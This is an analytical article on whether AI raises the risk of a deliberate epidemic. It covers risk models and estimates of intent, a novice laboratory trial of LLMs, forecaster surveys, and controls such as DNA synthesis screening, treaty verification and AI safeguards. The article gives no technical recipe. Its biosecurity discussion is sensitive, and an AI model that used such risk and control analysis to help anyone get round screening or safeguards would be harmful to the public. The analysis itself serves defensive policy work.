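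The AI scenario also depends heavily on assumptions about intent. Righetti assumes that people are more likely to try if they know that AI improves their chances, so he doubles the rate of attempts for everyone except specialists. With the figures in the table, the yearly risk rises from about 0.17% to 1.4%. Without the doubling, it would reach only 0.8%. Nearly half of the increase comes from a judgement about how people would react to better AI, which researchers cannot check by testing an AI model.

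He estimated intent in four ways.

- *Past cases.* A database of attempts to acquire unconventional weapons has 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. A review of case studies found about two science graduates who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. This suggests a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year.
- *Other rare violence.* Known plots to assassinate US presidents suggest about 0.1 per million.
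- *Extreme beliefs.* Combining the number of people who hold certain extreme beliefs with the share of extremists who turn violent gives a lower bound, which could be as little as 0.00002 per million.
- *Forecasts.* Specialists and superforecasters gave answers of up to 100 per million. Righetti treats these as an upper bound and suspects that some people misread the question.

The highest of these figures is five million times the lowest. He chose 0.03 per million for graduates, which is sensible because it lies between the estimates from the two methods based on actual violence, but a careful person could easily have chosen a number ten times higher or lower.

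Historical records are also incomplete. The United States has had about eight public cases involving one well-known poison this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was more than ten a year. Because terrorism comes in waves, an average over several decades can be a poor guide to the next decade. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s.

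### How the laboratory trial compares

In the trial with 153 novices, the share who completed all the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with LLMs than without. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from minus 9 to plus 6, which excludes the skill threshold of plus 10. The threshold also requires a full project, which is harder than the trial's separate tasks, though it allows three months instead of eight weeks. This is fairly good evidence that the LLMs of mid-2025 fell short of the threshold, but it doesn't show whether the models of late 2026 also do.

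After learning the trial's results, forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected slow progress. Their median prediction was that 7% of the LLM group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the success rate without LLMs stayed at 6.6%, as in the 2025 trial, the gain in 2030 would be less than half of that needed to meet the threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, because forecasters have been badly wrong about AI before.

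The risk depends on how quickly attackers could succeed as well as on the final success rate, because most would-be attackers give up. Righetti estimates that 32% of those who put in a month of work would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. At present, most of the graduates who could succeed would need at least a year. An AI model that helped only the most patient people would therefore add little to the risk, while one that made success possible within three months would add much more.

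### What other forecasters expect

In the largest survey of experts on this subject, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%. This can't be compared directly with Righetti's estimate of 0.15%, because the survey covers every human cause but only larger epidemics. The two estimates also aren't independent, since Righetti worked on both and used the survey's data in his own.

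The specialists' median estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

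Taken literally, this means the experts' estimate should now be 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to 77 forecasters some months after o3 had passed the test, their median was still 0.3%. The panels and the exact wording differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasters gave the test result less weight once it had happened than when it was hypothetical.

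In that later survey, forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Laboratory accidents counted as human-caused. After the forecasters learned that LLMs had made no detectable difference in the trial, the median estimate among the 65 who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

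They also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold increase in the success rate to only slightly more than double the risk. This makes sense if skill is one of several obstacles, and if the total risk includes accidents and attacks by people who don't need help from LLMs.

An older forecasting tournament, held in 2022, asked about a far worse event. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within a five-year period. For the years up to 2030, superforecasters said 0.25% and biosecurity specialists 1.22%. For the years up to 2050, the figures were 1.5% and 8%. Only 14 specialists answered. Participants in the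 same tournament thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Forecast | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | Human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028 | 0.3% |
| The same, if AI matches top virologists on a test | The same | 1.5% |
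| Forecasting Research Institute, before the trial results | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage | 0.3% |
| The same, after the trial results | The same | 0.2% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, by the end of 2030 | 0.25% |
| 2022 tournament, specialists | The same | 1.22% |

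None of these questions is specifically about lone actors. The 0.3% includes epidemics caused by accidents and by states, so it isn't the chance of a terrorist epidemic alone. The medians also hide wide disagreement. In the survey of 77 forecasters, even the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

### Would attackers choose this weapon?

Some analysts doubt that many attackers would want a biological weapon even if they could make one. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A failed attack wastes money and can expose the whole group, so terrorists tend to prefer cheap, reliable methods. Byman and Subrahmanian conclude that AI is likely to make low-level attackers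 modestly more competent and will matter most in areas such as propaganda and recruitment.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. Terrorists have quickly adopted new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but they still mostly attack with whatever is at hand. By 2026, researchers could not confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although President Obama had warned in 2009 that terrorists might attack "from a few key strokes on the computer".

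Terrorists may avoid biological weapons partly because they are hard to make, and this reason weakens as the work gets easier. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the 11 September attacks because of its scale and complexity, but then carried it out. However, AI also makes ordinary attacks easier. Indian investigators reportedly allege that a suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT to learn about explosives. If every kind of weapon gets easier to make, biological weapons may still be harder to make than the alternatives.

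A second reply is that the number-times-intent argument depends on a few exceptional people, not typical terrorists, and we can learn little about them from statistics on what most attackers prefer. This is a fair point, but it also makes the argument hard to test, because we should expect a long run of attacks with guns and knives whether or not such people exist.

Ability and intent may also be linked, which multiplying their rates does not account for. David Manheim, a risk researcher, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and the journalist who interviewed him adds that those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. If the qualities that help a person complete months of careful laboratory work, such as patience and a stable life, also make mass murder less appealing, then multiplying average rates overstates the danger. AI that reduced the need for those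 qualities would weaken this protection, though nobody has measured how strong the protection is.

These numbers can be criticized as guesses. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the research then available was often speculative and weak in its methods. The research has improved since, but years without an epidemic still provide little evidence for choosing between the competing estimates. If the yearly chance of an epidemic were 1%, there would be a 78% chance of getting through 25 years without one, and if it were 0.15%, that chance would be 96%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula for biological attacks but leaves the frequency of attempts and the harm from each one blank.

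A government that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide how much to spend on it, and if it spends nothing, it has in effect decided that the risk is negligible. A model like Righetti's is better used to find out where people disagree. His reviewers' ranges widened at each step, spanning a factor of about ten for the number of people who could make a virus, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. The 0.15% should therefore not be quoted without its range.

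Exaggerating the threat also has drawbacks. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue that devoting money and attention to hypothetical catastrophes leaves less for the attacks that terrorists actually commit, and that public alarm can push governments into harmful decisions. That is a good reason to prefer precautions that would be useful even without an attack, such as those that also limit natural outbreaks.

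### The skilled insider

Righetti estimates that specialists make up only about an eighth of the people who could carry out an attack today but account for about 70% of the risk. He thinks they are ten times as likely as other graduates to try, because they are more aware of the possibility and can expect a better chance of success. Most of the experts who spoke to Transformer also worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. If both used AI, a disgruntled postdoctoral virologist would be much more likely to succeed than an angry person with no training.

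The evidence for the tenfold difference is thin, consisting of reasoning, a survey and very few cases, chiefly that of Bruce Ivins, whose guilt was never tested in court. The United States alone awards almost 10,000 doctorates a year in biology and biomedical science, and attacks by people with these degrees are extremely rare. If specialists were no more inclined to try than other graduates, the present risk, using the figures in the table, would fall from 0.17% to about 0.065%, but the risk after AI crosses the thresholds would fall only from 1.4% to 1.2%. AI would then have multiplied the risk by about 18, not eight.

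The more of today's danger comes from insiders, the less AI for novices changes the total risk, and the more it matters how much AI helps people who are already skilled. No public laboratory trial has measured how much it helps them. A doctorate is only a rough proxy for being an insider, since many people with biology doctorates no longer have access to a laboratory.

### Why deterrence works less well on individuals

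A government considering a biological attack has to think about how its enemies would retaliate, because other states can threaten its territory, its economy and its leaders' hold on power. According to CSIS, even governments that sponsor terrorists usually prefer limited, deniable operations because they fear direct confrontation with a stronger opponent. They also have reason to worry about what a group might do with an advanced capability once it has one.

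Organised groups have less to lose, but most have supporters whom an epidemic could kill. This may be one reason Islamic State and al-Qaeda directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person.

A lone actor may be hard to deter, because there is nothing to bomb or sanction and someone who expects to die has little reason to fear punishment. The FBI now uses the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who act mainly out of hatred of society and want it to collapse. Byman and Subrahmanian consider such people, along with apocalyptic cults, a bigger biological danger than ordinary terrorist groups, because many of them seek mass casualties and have no supporters to protect. No one knows how many of them would put in months of laboratory work.

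Individuals can still be deterred. Many criminals fear prison, and a person who expects to fail may never start. The difficulty of the work is therefore a deterrent in itself, probably the most important one for this kind of attacker, and better tools weaken it. In studies cited by Righetti, between 21% and 76% of lone actors revealed something about their plans beforehand, depending on how the researchers defined disclosure. This gives relatives, colleagues and the police a chance to intervene even when the threat of punishment would not have worked.

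## Where can an attempt still be stopped?

If punishment doesn't deter an attacker, governments have to make the attempt fail or limit the harm it does. Fissile material gives them one very good place to intervene against nuclear weapons, because controlling it works against both states and terrorists.

Biology has no single point of control equivalent to fissile material. Governments and companies can control DNA orders, pathogen collections, laboratories and AI models, but each of these controls will miss some attempts. Together, they can still stop more attempts than any one of them would alone. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has to get past four controls and each stops half of all attempts. If the controls work independently, only one attempt in 16 gets through. They probably aren't independent, though. A trusted scientist with a real job and a clean record might satisfy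 all four, so the overall share of attempts that get through could be much closer to one in two.

### A treaty without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. Governments spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets.

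Verification would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because living cultures multiply and most of the equipment also has civilian uses. Inspectors could still check whether a site's staff, records and purchases fit its stated purpose. UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden programme, but they needed four years and powers that few governments would accept unless they had just lost a war.

The treaty's members are trying again. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a working group with seven topics on its agenda, including compliance and verification. At its August 2026 session, delegates made the clearest progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology. They still disagreed widely about exports, because some governments want easier access to biological materials and know-how for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the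 right to refuse such exports.

After that session, the group had only five days of negotiation left. When the group met again in December, Guterres said the treaty also lacks a permanent body to assess scientific developments and a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to The Brussels Times. The group can only make recommendations to a review conference in 2027, so inspections are still a long way off.

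### Screening DNA orders

Treaty inspectors would look for government programmes. For individuals and small groups, the closest equivalent to controlling fissile material is synthesis screening, in which companies check DNA orders and customers for signs of misuse.

Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues that synthetic DNA is the best control point. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but they did compare DNA with more than 200 alternatives. Most ways of engineering a pathogen need synthetic DNA at some stage. An order shows what the customer wants as well as who the customer is, so it is far more informative than the sale of a pipette. Only about 200 companies in the world make gene-length DNA, with a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European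 Union.

Two hundred companies is a manageable number, though still far more than the 23 significant enrichment sites. More importantly, an attacker doesn't need to order DNA the way a bomb-maker needs uranium or plutonium. Laboratories already hold live pathogens, and the Institute for Progress considers securing them about as important as securing DNA orders.

To screen a DNA order, the company uses software to compare the sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the DNA. Staff follow up on anything doubtful and may refuse the order or report it.

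Free software makes the first check cheap. The second has been slower and more expensive, but a study cited by the Institute for Progress put its cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, with no loss of accuracy. For a typical gene order of $70 to $210, that reduces the cost of the check from 7–20% of the price to 0.6–1.7%.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. Members of an industry consortium have screened orders for more than a decade. But a company that screens pays the whole cost and gets very little of the benefit. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, either, so many companies see little reason to screen. Independent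 tests of the present system have found gaps.

### How many companies have to screen?

The Institute for Progress estimates that roughly 80% of DNA suppliers must screen orders before the risk falls meaningfully. The estimate draws on a model, built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, of someone trying to buy dangerous DNA. The model includes the probabilities that fear of getting caught deters the buyer, that the chosen company screens orders, that its screening works, that the police step in, and that the buyer tries again after a refusal. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% makes almost no difference, but the benefit grows quickly above 50% or 60%.

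Refusing orders would not achieve much on its own. If 80% of companies screen orders, screening catches 90% of dangerous ones, and the buyer picks a company at random, 28% of dangerous orders would still succeed. The model therefore relies heavily on attackers not knowing which companies screen, and on companies reporting suspicious customers to the police.

The paper compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a professional thief steals many cars and risks capture each time, while somebody planning a single attack might place very few orders.

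The paper treats 80% as a target rather than a threshold, and suggests that 75% would also reduce the risk substantially. Either figure would be hard to reach through a few big laws. The United States, China and the European Union have about 69% of gene-length suppliers, so even perfect compliance in all three would fall short unless companies elsewhere also screened. Without China, the share drops to 36%.

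### The law in late 2026

No government in the table yet requires every DNA supplier in its market to screen. The entries for the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand are current as of June 2026.

| | Position | Binding on suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy issued in November 2026; bills to cover the whole market in committee | Only those that want to sell to federally funded life scientists |
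| European Union | Screening included in the proposed Biotech Act | Not yet |
| United Kingdom | Mandatory screening a government priority | Not yet |
| New Zealand | Legislation introduced | Not yet |

The United States first tied DNA synthesis screening rules to federal funding in 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that scientists with federal life-science funding could buy DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework, but the government relied on the suppliers' own statements that they did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

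NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new requirements. Suppliers must be certified and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the suppliers and the software. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

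The new policy is stricter on benchtop synthesizers than the 2024 framework, which covered only their sale. It requires each machine to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, and NIST must verify the conditions for any offline use. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on a *Science* article, notes that machines already in use are exempt, although the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins. The exemption may not matter much for the most capable machines, since forecasters expect only a few dozen of them by 2030 and most have yet to be sold. However, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a Sentinel Bio post, say that as far as they can tell nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

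The policy's main limit is that it works through federal grants, so it does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who buy DNA with their own money. These include many of the people most useful to check. A future president can also revise it, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress has not guaranteed. Drew Endy of Stanford University, whom 王 quotes, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money in time.

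Only Congress can extend screening to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would cover every U.S. or foreign company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to customers in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the regulations. Auditors would test companies at random intervals, and courts could impose damages of up to $500,000 on an individual and $750,000 on a company. A second bipartisan bill with a similar purpose, H.R. 10197, went to a House committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026).

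The only screening bill to pass either chamber is much weaker. H.R. 3029, which the House passed in July, would have NIST develop voluntary standards "without new federal mandates" (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*). According to BillTrack50, it would give NIST $5 million a year and has been with a Senate committee since 21 July. All three bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the new Congress meets in January 2027. NTI wants legislators to merge the two stronger ones and pass the result early in the new session.

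Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for it in a June 2026 letter, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers also have a commercial motive, because those that already screen compete with rivals that save money by not screening.

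American rules may also spread abroad through trade. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without an international agreement. The Institute for Progress gives the example of a German supplier that bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Chinese suppliers have the same reason to screen, but only if they sell to such customers.

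### AI safeguards, laboratories and the police

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous biological requests, run separate filters that block such requests and answers, and can suspend users' accounts. A company can improve these safeguards without waiting for a law, but it can't do much about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The filters also block some legitimate biologists. Managed access can reduce this problem by having people prove who they are and what they do before they can use the most sensitive tools. Christine Wormuth of NTI recommends it as one of several layers alongside DNA screening. The Institute for Progress proposes a single credential that scientists could use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies, so they wouldn't have to prove themselves repeatedly.

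Controls on laboratories and pathogens are older than DNA screening. Many countries license the laboratories that hold the most dangerous organisms and vet the people who work there. In July 2026 the United States added a policy on high-risk research. Scientists, institutions and funders must each attest that a project falls outside the prohibited categories before it can go ahead, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Federally funded work abroad must also meet American standards. These rules mainly reduce accidents and limit what an insider could misuse, so they complement DNA screening, which is better suited to catching outsiders. Joshua and colleagues report that Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on contract and automated laboratories, which could also check what their customers request.

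All these controls work better if somebody acts on the warnings. A refused DNA order, a blocked AI request and a colleague's worry might each look harmless alone, but together they could justify a visit from the police. Even a lax investigation disrupted Aum Shinrikyo's work. Under the new American policy, screening systems will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Most of those reports will probably concern honest scientists, so the FBI will need enough biologists to identify the real threats.

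### Defences that work against any outbreak

If every control fails, a country can still limit the damage. The measures don't depend on how an outbreak started, so they also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents.

*Early detection* prevents the most cases when a disease is spreading fast. If each infected person infects two others, doctors who recognise an outbreak three rounds of infection sooner face an eighth as many new cases. Hospitals can look for unusual clusters of illness, and laboratories can sequence samples of sewage or airport waste water to find pathogens before many people are ill. These systems are patchy at present. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

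*Protective equipment* can work before anyone has identified the pathogen, because a well-fitted respirator filters out most airborne particles whatever they contain. But people must have respirators and wear them properly, which is easier to arrange for nurses and power-station staff than for a whole population. *Clean indoor air*, from better ventilation, filters or ultraviolet lamps, protects people without any effort on their part, but refitting millions of buildings is slow and expensive. Neither measure would do much against a disease that spreads through food or water.

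Together, these defences can stop an epidemic even if each is only partly effective. Suppose that each case leads to 2.5 others, and that clean air and respirators each cut transmission by 30%. Each case then leads to about 1.2 others, so the epidemic still grows, but far more slowly. If faster detection and isolation cut transmission by another quarter, the number falls to about 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. These percentages are invented, and the effects of real measures overlap.

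*Vaccines* can end an epidemic if one already exists for the disease, as the smallpox vaccine did in New York in 1947. A new disease is much harder to stop this way. Scientists designed one of the Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome, but testing and manufacturing took most of a year. Low-income countries then waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to the Institute for Progress.

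AI can help defenders to design vaccines and drugs, spot unusual patterns in health data and judge whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is likely to be dangerous. Defenders can also use it openly, with large budgets and the best laboratories, which most attackers lack. But designing a vaccine was already the quick part of the response. To strengthen defence as much as attack, AI will also need to shorten trials, production and distribution, which depend on factories, regulators and public trust. The Institute for Progress therefore sees DNA screening as a way to buy time while governments build better defences. Sentinel Bio's staff concede that advances in AI and biology could make screening less robust than they had hoped.

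Good defences may also discourage attacks, because an attacker who expects little effect has less reason to try. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds an American strategy around this idea and adds better methods of tracing an attack to its source. Both deterrents are likely to work better on governments than on lone actors.

### The costs, and the problem of states

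Screening for the few biologists who might order something dangerous places a burden on all of them. S. 3741 is meant to limit that burden by allowing faster reviews for established institutions and exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. Faster reviews are a sensible compromise, but they would also mean less scrutiny of skilled insiders, who may account for most of the present risk. Kevin Esvelt, who supports the November policy, expects it to create an enormous amount of work for universities' biosafety officers, according to 王.

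The July policy on high-risk research has drawn more criticism. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, says the policy's wording could prove anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", in an article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. If it does, it could weaken the science that vaccines and treatments depend on.

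Screening DNA orders looks much better value. In an analysis cited by the Institute for Progress, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimate that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. That implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefit comes from avoiding pandemics, so it depends on how likely a deliberate one is. Estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so the ratio could easily be far higher than 3.5, or below 1.

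These controls do little about governments, which have built by far the largest biological arsenals. A state with its own laboratories can make its own DNA, train its own staff and run AI models without anyone else's filters. Screening might inconvenience a poor country that has to buy abroad, but it would not have stopped the Soviet Union. It is still worth keeping because individuals are much easier to obstruct, but other measures are needed for governments, which inspections and the threat of retaliation can influence. Vaccines, clean air and early detection reduce the harm from an attack by either, which is the best argument for spending more on them even though they will take longer to build than a screening system.
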